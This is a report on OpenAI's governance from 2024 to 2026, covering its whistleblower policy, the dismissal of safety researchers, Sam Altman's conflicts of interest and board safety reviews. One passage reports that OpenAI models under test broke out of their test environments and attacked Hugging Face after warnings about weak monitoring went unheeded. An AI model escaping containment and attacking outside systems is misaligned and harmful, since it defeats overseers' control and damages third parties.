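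The two states also differ on when OpenAI must tell them about changes. California's memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain major steps, such as a change in the company's control or mission, but amending the guidelines is not one of them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists eight commitments. None mentions guidelines or conflict policies, but one is to give the attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". A rule that let managers tell directors less about new products could require notice if OpenAI considered it significant.

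### The Mission and Strategy committee reappears

The California memorandum also shows that the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy committee was still part of OpenAI's plans in October 2025. Its members must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with the office beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. Senior people from the company must be available every quarter.

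The board had therefore probably not dissolved the committee or merged it with another by then. The clause also gives committee members a practical reason to stay informed, since a state official may ask them questions they would be embarrassed to be unable to answer. It does not entitle them to any particular information from managers, and executives could prepare the briefing for the meeting. The memorandum does not require either side to publish what they discuss or confirm that they met.

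The guidelines and conflict policies still appear to be unpublished as of December 2026. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to explain in its first report how it judges directors' independence. The Foundation's tax return for 2025, due by mid-November 2026 if OpenAI again took the longest extension, should show whether the Foundation's Audit Committee still oversees the conflict policy or that work has moved to the company.

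## The whistleblower hotline and reports from staff, 2024 to 2026

The whistleblower hotline was the only March 2024 measure that let an ordinary employee initiate a report to the board without going through senior management. But someone who works for OpenAI opens each report, and directors receive it only if that person passes it on.

### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI opened the hotline in April 2024 and called it the Integrity Line, according to OpenAI (2026). Staff can use it anonymously at any hour.

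A month later the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in June. It is unclear whether the directors knew about the terms before Vox published them.

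The hotline would have been a poor way to tell them. Lawyers presumably drafted the agreements, and OpenAI's legal team is one of the groups that handle reports. The people with the most reason to complain had also left the company, and the policy OpenAI later published covered only officers, employees and contract workers.

On 4 June a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter. VentureBeat reported that the signatories included former OpenAI employees Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The group asked companies to set up a "verifiable anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk with the board, regulators and independent organisations. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

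OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These measures met the request for anonymity but not the request for a verifiable route to the board. The company had not said publicly who received the hotline's reports, and the week-old committee included Altman.

In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with its workers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and made them give up their right to the compensation that federal law offers whistleblowers.

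Members of Congress also wanted to know how the system worked. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, senators asked OpenAI "to whom those channels report". Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked about protections for whistleblowers and against conflicts of interest, so they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

OpenAI's published policy, dated October 2024, partly addressed the complaint. It confirmed that OpenAI does not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other agencies, which was the complaint's main point. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German whistleblower organisation, linked the policy's publication to the revelations about the exit terms.

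### Who reads the reports

OpenAI revised the policy on 12 January 2026. Both versions distinguish misconduct, such as fraud or breaking a rule, from disagreement with a decision that breaks no rule.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of misconduct | Company staff investigate; "certain categories" go directly to the board's Audit Committee | Company staff investigate and may notify the Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are |
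| Safety concerns that allege no misconduct | The teams responsible for the subject deal with them | The Compliance team reviews them with experts, and may refer them to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC |
| Reply to the person who reported | Possible feedback, case by case, for people who give their names | For misconduct, an update within 30 days in normal circumstances; for safety concerns, a notice when the review ends |

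Under the version from OpenAI (2024), a complaint about a product launch that didn't allege misconduct counted as a concern about a business decision, so it went to the people in charge of the launch. An employee who thought a week was too short to test GPT-4o could have reported this anonymously, but the report might have gone to the managers who had set the date.

The 2026 version is better on this point. OpenAI (2026) lists gaps in launch processes and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework among the safety concerns that staff can escalate, and it names the SSC as a possible recipient for the first time. The wording on misconduct is weaker, because it no longer assigns any category of report to the Audit Committee. But the earlier version did not list those categories, so the practice may not have changed.

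Compliance manages the hotline and decides what happens to each safety concern. It checks whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision with enough information. If so, Compliance can treat the matter as settled, even if the decision was a bad one. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. There is a good case for such a filter, since staff at an AI company often disagree about safety and directors who work a few hours a week can't review every disagreement. But the filter also lets company employees decide which disagreements the directors hear about.

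Reports about senior executives are harder to handle. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, and the investigator reports the findings to "the appropriate manager". If the complaint were about Altman, the findings would have to go to the board, but the policy does not specify this. An employee as wary of Altman as Sutskever was in 2023 would have to trust a compliance officer whose superiors ultimately answer to Altman.

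The hotline's protections for anonymity seem well designed. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and OpenAI now also says it cannot access the metadata that would reveal who sent a report. But a report can still reveal who wrote it if it contains details that only a few people knew, which is more likely on safety teams because they are small.

Contract workers can also use the hotline, but OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first if it involves no OpenAI employees and is not an emergency.

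*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI had assessed the 2024 policy with a group of experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. The policy had little competition. In a survey of five developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic and xAI replied that they had policies but kept them private.

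### What California law added

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it legally binds large developers to the safety commitments they publish. It also protects whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

A developer may not prevent these employees from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation.

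The most important rule for directors is that the company must share these reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

The law now requires large developers to share qualifying reports with their directors, so Compliance can no longer decide whether OpenAI's directors learn of the gravest dangers. Before this, no AI law prevented OpenAI from closing its voluntary hotline or keeping every report from the board. The new requirement is closer to what the open letter asked for than anything OpenAI had offered in 2024.

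The rule allows a report to reach the directors after the release it warns about. If an employee reported on 5 January that the company was about to release a model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, the company could wait until the end of March to show the directors the report, even if the release took place on 20 January. A complaint that managers had failed to tell the directors about a harmless new chatbot, as happened with ChatGPT, would not qualify. The law also does not cover an engineer who notices a danger but whose job does not involve managing it.

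OpenAI's revised policy appeared less than two weeks after the law took effect, but it mentions the law only to explain that staff can report violations to the attorney general. It does not mention quarterly reports to directors or monthly updates on safety concerns. OpenAI may handle both in an internal procedure, but employees reading the policy would learn only that Compliance "may" take their concern to the SSC, which could affect whether they report it.

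Staff concerns could also reach the board indirectly, because the attorney general's office can meet with the Mission and Strategy committee. If staff have reported a problem to the state, officials could raise it with directors whom management has not told.

### A warning that went to executives

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn them of their concern that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the reporters' summary, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and they added no security measures. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for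 sharing AI models.

The summary describes emails to executives and does not mention the hotline or the board. The employees followed the policy's recommendation to raise safety concerns through normal business channels first. They could then have escalated the matter, since the policy lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern.

This would not necessarily have informed the directors. Compliance would have found that the responsible executives knew about the problem and had decided to go ahead. Under the policy, it could have concluded that the right people had made the decision and closed the matter, or that the issue was serious enough for the SSC. If the danger was specific and grave enough to fall under SB 53, and the two employees worked on such risks and used the channel, directors should have seen an anonymous report within a quarter.

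A policy requiring Compliance to tell the SSC whenever executives reject a written safety warning would have removed the doubt. It would produce some trivial notices, but far fewer than a rule covering every launch, because most employees do not send top executives written warnings.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

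Critics regard the dismissals as punishment for working with outsiders. Koch (2026) pointed to the timing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. On 12 September, Altman had called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea". About two weeks later, Brockman signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators, and the dismissals followed within days. Koch founded AIWI and supports whistleblowers professionally, so this is an advocate's account. But AIWI had praised OpenAI's policy in January, which suggests that Koch was not looking for a reason to attack it.

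The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
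- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to Koch, he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

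OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of violations without giving specifics, but later reports supplied some. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that disappearing messages were turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

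OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks. Police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, and model designs are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Disappearing messages make it impossible to check afterwards what someone disclosed. But they are also an ordinary precaution for sensitive discussions, and Sutskever used a disappearing email to reach OpenAI's directors in 2023.

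The written rules favour OpenAI. Its policy protects people who raise concerns inside the company or with public authorities, which does not include raising them with METR or Redwood Research. It also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. SB 53 would probably not protect conversations with outside evaluators either. But Korbak had permission to talk to METR, so his case depends on what he disclosed and what his instructions were. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its rules for the investigation "in real time". Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI retaliated or responded justifiably to a leak without seeing the evidence it says it has.

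A similar dispute followed OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he claimed that his discussions with outsiders were normal at the company, and several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. After two such disputes, OpenAI's staff have good reason to want the limits on such discussions in writing.

### What the directors heard

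On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter giving their side of the story to the board's safety committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They had apparently also sent it by email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

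According to the letter, some directors also had direct contact with safety staff. By his own account, Balesni had pursued his work with other companies "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", meaning the top executives. The directors concerned could easily contradict this if it were false. Directors probably learn more from such conversations than from an anonymous form, because they can ask questions. But employees have to feel safe enough to talk to them, and one employee who did so was out of a job by October.

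Wang's case may do the most to discourage staff from reporting. By the researchers' account, she told the executive within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident. If OpenAI dismissed her for that, the next employee who makes such a mistake may keep quiet. If OpenAI had another reason, it has not given it, so her colleagues have only her version. Reports of phone checks could also put people off the hotline, even if its technical protection is good, because employees may doubt that the company would leave an anonymous critic alone.

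On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They noted that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had left out the two employees' warning about monitoring. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

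Neither version of OpenAI's policy, nor the web page that introduces it, gives any figures on the hotline's use, such as how many reports OpenAI has received since April 2024 or how many reached the Audit Committee or the SSC. They also don't disclose whether any report changed a decision. Whistleblower-Netzwerk and its partners want companies to publish their policies first, then evidence of how well their systems work. The total number of reports would be hard to interpret alone, since a low number could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid. The number of safety concerns that Compliance closed without telling a director would be more useful, and OpenAI could publish it without identifying anyone.

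## Executives' outside interests, 2025 to 2026

The conflict-of-interest policy is easier to test than the hotline because the Musk trial and a Wall Street Journal investigation revealed several deals between OpenAI and companies in which its executives had an interest. Altman was the executive in most of them. The fullest evidence concerns the fusion company Helion Energy, which OpenAI's directors first discussed in late 2022.

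### What Altman owns

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) gives their values at the end of 2025. Three of them made up almost the entire total:

- Helion, $1.7 billion
- the payments company Stripe, $633 million
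- Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs, $258 million

The list also included the chip maker Cerebras and four smaller technology and drug companies. The ninth company was the online forum Reddit. Altman's shares in it were worth more than $600 million when it went public in 2024, but he had sold them by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's old board reportedly lacked an overview like Molo's list. But the list became public through a lawsuit, and it does not show whether the directors had ever seen anything similar. It also covered only companies that already had a deal with OpenAI. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises the Journal's investigation.

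Altman's pay makes these stakes matter more than they would for most chief executives. He earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024 and holds no OpenAI shares directly. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that he admitted in court to having an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator. A chief executive with a large shareholding loses money if the company overpays a supplier, but Altman would lose little, and he would gain if he owned part of the supplier. He has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line at the bank JPMorgan, so their value matters to him even if he doesn't plan to sell them.

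### The Helion proposal of 2022

Altman testified that he first invested in Helion in 2015. He became its chairman that year, and in 2021 he supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round. GeekWire reported from the trial that he now owns about a third of the company. Helion is trying to build the first commercial fusion power plant and has no revenue.

Altman said that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He had the most to gain from the idea. Zilis, who left the board in 2023, testified about what was almost certainly the same proposal. According to Local News Matters, she said that Altman and Brockman did not vote and that the directors knew of their stakes in Helion.

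OpenAI was therefore already practising disclosure and recusal more than a year before the board announced its stronger conflict-of-interest policy. The March 2024 measures may have made these practices more formal and reliable.

Zilis's testimony seems to conflict with the complaint that the old board knew too little about Altman's investments. Both can be true if Altman disclosed a stake when a deal came up but never gave the directors a full list.

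The directors also could not tell from the disclosure of the stake whether the deal was any good. Zilis called the deal "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". Luciano-Adams reported that she also found the discussions short on "candor" and "substance". Zilis is close to Musk and had reason to be critical, but the technology was unproven. The directors needed advice from someone who understood fusion and owned no part of Helion. Neither news account of her testimony mentions such an adviser.

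OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He told the court that the agreement gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power later, and Brockman called it a "non-binding" roadmap. It is unclear whether OpenAI signed it before or after the board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy that March.

### The $500 million request

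The Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had proposed a much larger commitment, with OpenAI providing roughly half of the about $1 billion that Helion hoped to raise. Helion was behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough and was running short of cash. The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. Altman's stake, worth about $1.65 billion at the old price, would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper.

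OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, and Altman took no part in the formal decision. The employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided an internal Slack channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court. Neither Business Today nor the House Oversight Committee, which quotes the Journal's article in its letter to Altman, identifies who made the decision or mentions a board vote.

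OpenAI reached an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035. Lamba (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*, reported that Altman left Helion's board on 23 March 2026, as the two companies began to explore working together "at significant scale". Altman said he would keep his financial interest in Helion and stay out of any negotiations. Under the terms then being discussed, OpenAI would at first receive an eighth of Helion's output, rising to 5 gigawatts by 2030.

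To meet these figures, Helion would need about 100 reactors by 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, and about 1,000 by 2035, because it expects each reactor to produce about 50 megawatts. In March 2026 it had not shown that it could produce more electricity than it used, and the companies had not chosen a site. Altman testified in May that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion. He said he was aware of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but not familiar with its details.

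| When | Step | Altman's part | The directors' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Possible power deal | Asked the board to explore it and vouched for it | Heard about it from Altman and knew of the stakes; Altman and Brockman did not vote |
| 2024 | First power agreement | Says he stayed out of it on both sides | Not public |
| By April 2026 | Proposed investment of about $500 million | Made the proposal but took no part in the formal decision | Not public |
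| March 2026 | Second power agreement | Says he knew of it but not its details | Not public |

More is known about what the directors heard in 2022 than about any later step, although most of the later steps took place under a stronger policy. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies where* (2026), a brief summary in an e-commerce newsletter, mentions employees and board members who were unaware of the Helion and Stoke Space proposals or uncomfortable with them. Business Today's much fuller account mentions only employees, so the summary is weak evidence that some directors learned of the proposals late.

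Taylor, however, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. As chair, Taylor is the director most likely to know. If he is right, Altman probably told at least some directors about the investment proposal himself. But the Journal's article gives no dates, so Altman could have been open with Taylor long after employees had begun to study the deal.

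### Whether the refusal shows that the policy works

OpenAI refused Altman's request for $500 million for Helion, which he partly owned, even though he had survived a dismissal and had the board's full confidence. The refusal led Helion to cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. It is the best evidence that OpenAI's handling of conflicts has some effect, though Altman's absence from the formal decision presumably made it easier for others to say no.

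The employees who reviewed Altman's proposal worked for him. Some were reluctant to share their views in the channel created for that purpose, so anyone who later read the discussion may have missed the strongest doubts. If Altman had gone to the Audit Committee first, its members could have chosen the reviewers and asked for their opinions in private. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he did, though he may have.

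OpenAI may also have refused for ordinary business reasons. The employees' doubts were about fusion, and they might have advised against investing in Helion even if Altman had owned none of it. The policy is harder to apply when a deal looks attractive and the directors have to decide whether that is partly because of who proposed it.

Altman could still profit after the refusal, because OpenAI's name is valuable to Helion even if OpenAI never buys any electricity. According to Business Today, Helion has cited its power contract with OpenAI in talks with prospective investors. At a valuation of $15 billion, Altman's stake in Helion would be worth about $4.5 billion on paper, almost three times its value at the end of 2025.

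Directors usually test for conflicts by asking whether a deal is fair to their own organisation, so they can overlook how it benefits an executive's outside investments. If a right to buy future power from Helion costs OpenAI little, they could reasonably approve it in a few minutes. They would also need to ask how much the agreement might add to the value of Altman's shares in Helion, and whether OpenAI should charge Helion for that benefit or prevent it from using the contract to attract investors.

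OpenAI can evidently refuse its chief executive's proposals, but there is much less evidence that its independent directors hear about those proposals before his subordinates start working on them.

### What recusal covered

When Molo asked what his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves an interested executive free to suggest a deal and argue for it. An executive can have a lot of influence in those early stages, when someone decides to study Helion rather than other power companies.

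Altman helped negotiate OpenAI's content partnership with Reddit, a company in which he had a large stake. OpenAI agreed to the deal, which GeekWire puts at $200 million, in May 2024, two months after the board announced its stronger conflict-of-interest policy. Altman testified that the deal grew out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people from OpenAI were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms. Altman called this "standard corporate recusal", while Molo called it an "obvious conflict".

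According to Altman, the directors knew about the conflict in advance and decided that his knowledge was worth the risk. But a negotiator can influence the price long before the directors see the final terms, and they cannot easily tell whether someone else would have got a better price. Using a disinterested negotiator, with Altman as an adviser, would have been safer, though the negotiations might have taken longer.

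Recusal from Helion's deals also did not cover decisions about its competitors. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing Helion's board. A long contract with another power company would reduce OpenAI's need for Helion's power, so an executive who wanted to protect Helion could delay that contract without discussing Helion. There is no evidence that Altman did this, but a director who watched only the Helion deals would not notice such a delay.

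Leaving Helion's board ended Altman's duty to the company as a director, but part of the conflict remains because he still owns about a third of it. He had also given up the chair of the nuclear company Oklo in April 2025 to "avoid conflict of interest" and leave room for a deal with OpenAI, The Next Web reported. Both departures came as larger deals were in prospect. For two years after announcing its stronger conflict-of-interest policy, OpenAI's board apparently allowed him to chair a company that had an agreement to supply OpenAI.

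Business Today reports that Altman asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. OpenAI did not pay Helion, so the usual kind of policy, which covers only a company's own transactions, would not have required Altman to disclose the request. But OpenAI's directors had good reason to want to know about it, because an investor might agree to such a request to please Altman and expect better terms from OpenAI in return.

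### Cerebras, Stoke Space and Merge Labs

Reuters put Altman's stake in Cerebras at $3.2 million, small compared with Cerebras's $10 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI from October 2026, puts the contract at $20 billion, possibly because it had grown. It also names Brockman and D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders, so two of OpenAI's most senior executives and one of its outside directors had an interest in the same contract. The board had enough other members to decide without them, but OpenAI has not published who reviewed the deal or whether the three men recused themselves.

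In the summer of 2025 Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about a partnership that would include building data centres in space. According to Business Today, he proposed that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling stake. His family office, Hydrazine, already owned shares in the company. Business Today attributes that investment to Altman's husband and the Journal attributes it to Altman, but under the IRS's sample policy it would be Altman's interest either way. People close to OpenAI told the Journal that the discussions were no longer active.

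There is no public evidence that the board reviewed the Stoke proposal, or of when the directors heard about it. If the talks ended before the directors considered a deal, Altman could have spent months discussing a takeover of a company he partly owned without breaking a conflict-of-interest policy like the IRS sample.

The House Oversight Committee's letter also mentions that Brockman owns part of Altman's family fund and has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed. If that fund is Hydrazine, Brockman may have had an interest in Stoke too. His investments also complicate recusal, because a company's president is an obvious person to take over when the chief executive steps aside. OpenAI's directors would first have to check whether Brockman owned a share of the same investment.

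OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge Labs, a start-up that develops brain-computer interfaces, and that the two would collaborate on AI. Altman co-founded Merge Labs and sits on its board but holds no equity in it, so his conflict of interest is not financial. He could truthfully leave the company off a form that asked only about financial interests, as he could have done with the OpenAI Startup Fund. The directors presumably knew about his role anyway, but they still had to decide whether a founder who wanted the company to succeed should influence how much OpenAI invested. OpenAI has not described how they handled this.

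### The directors who judge these conflicts

OpenAI's position is that every director except Altman is independent. Not For Private Gain accepts that this is correct on a narrow definition, since nobody else on the board works for the company. But in September 2026 the coalition counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the Foundation's ten directors. Besides Altman and the two heads of customer companies, Vélez and Vince, they were:

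- Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models
- D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs Poe, a major OpenAI customer
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres

None of these ties gives the five outside directors a reason to favour Helion, and they have no known personal financial interest in it. The greater risk is that they depend on OpenAI's management. A director whose company buys OpenAI's models may hesitate to annoy the chief executive. Directors who have declared their own conflicts may also be more tolerant of other people's.

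There are practical arguments for having such people on the board. Customers see how well the products work, and someone who has invested in data centres can tell whether a computing contract is overpriced. A board with no commercial ties would probably know less about the business and depend more on what managers told it.

OpenAI could keep this expertise and still have directors without such ties review conflicts. The coalition listed no such ties for Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone and Seligman. But Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, as does Christiano, who joined later. That leaves three people for the company's audit and risk committee, the minimum size for an audit committee under stock exchange rules. OpenAI has not named the committee's members.

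### Requests from Congress and ten states

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. Its chairman, James Comer, wanted to know whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of start-ups in which they have a stake. The committee set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing from a senior OpenAI officer on how the company identifies conflicts of interest, and for documents about the audit committee that reviews them. There is no public sign of a reply.

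Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to give OpenAI's filings extra scrutiny before it sold shares to the public. In their letter, quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, they alleged that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". The group did not include the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had set the conditions for OpenAI's restructuring.

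State pension funds often buy shares through index funds, which would have to include a company as large as OpenAI. In Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), the attorneys general describe the pension funds as likely "forced buyers". In their letter, they asked how OpenAI's board had reviewed, approved or rejected deals that benefited companies in which Altman had a stake, which is the information missing about Helion and Stoke. They also asked what OpenAI had done since 2023 about his failure to disclose investments, and how it would manage his conflicts of interest once it was public, according to Beecher Local's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* (2026).

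The SEC declined to comment, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law. Both letters relied on the Journal's reporting, so they are not independent evidence that Altman did anything wrong. They may also have been partly political. The Journal noted that Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and that critics accuse Musk and other OpenAI rivals of trying to turn regulators against the company. The questions are still reasonable, and OpenAI could answer most of them without revealing commercial secrets.

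### What the Musk verdict left open

Musk lost his case on 18 May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had enriched himself at the charity's expense, or whether his recusals were adequate. A ruling on the merits might not have settled whether the recusals were adequate, because Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the directors' review of each outside deal was only part of the background. Altman's lawyers dismissed the cross-examination about his honesty and investments as "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". But the most useful evidence came from Altman, who confirmed his stake in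 Helion and explained under oath what he meant by recusal.

### The unpublished prospectus

If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus could reveal more than the trial did. US securities rules generally require a company going public to list recent transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest. The company must also describe its policy for reviewing them, so investors would learn something about the conflict policy that OpenAI has kept private since March 2024.

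OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. As of early December, OpenAI appears not to have published the confidential draft that Wehner reported in June, so it has not yet made these disclosures. They should include the agreements with Helion, and probably the Cerebras contract if the stakes in it count as material. The rules do not require a company to list deals it turned down or abandoned, so the prospectus could leave out the $500 million request for Helion and the approach to Stoke Space.

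## Model releases and safety incidents, 2025 to 2026

Members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now learn about at least some new models before OpenAI releases them, and they have used this information to delay several. It is much less clear what they learn about models that OpenAI only tests internally. In July 2026, such models attacked another company, and OpenAI has not said whether the directors knew about the earlier warning signs.

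### Kolter's testimony on delayed releases

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that models had also been delayed many other times because the committee asked for information or more data before its "final review", and that the company had never pushed back.

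Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was under oath, and company staff could easily have contradicted him. The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays, because they mean that directors received something before a release, noticed it was incomplete and made the company wait while they asked for the rest. Toner had complained that the old board could not check the company's safety processes in this way.

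In his published answers, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long. A two-day wait for a missing document and a two-month wait over a dangerous capability would both count as delays. The SSC has had some power to delay releases since September 2024, so both formal requests may predate the restructuring. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because managers might accept a short delay but fight a long one.

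Kolter could also count only the models that reached his committee, not releases that managers considered too minor for review. OpenAI could clear up most of this with a short list of models, dates and reasons, which Not For Private Gain has requested. The list might also show whether the SSC reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that the model's release had broken California's AI safety law, a claim OpenAI disputes.

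### What the restructuring agreements added

OpenAI wrote the SSC's original rules itself and could have changed them. In October 2025 it accepted similar rules as conditions of its restructuring. Announcing the deal, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The agreements made the SSC a committee of the nonprofit with four main powers:

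- It oversees how the company handles safety and security when it develops and releases models.
- It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the company to reduce risks, if necessary by halting a release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings.

Under the third power, the SSC can very likely delay a release without the full board, because the agreements give that authority to the committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), a profile of Kolter, also describes a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases.

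Only some of these powers give the directors information. The committee can halt a release only if it knows about it and has a reason to worry. The approval right is more useful because the company has to explain its plans to get the committee's consent. The chair's right to observe meetings also helps, since Kolter can hear the company's directors talk without waiting for a briefing, though he hears only what managers bring to that board.

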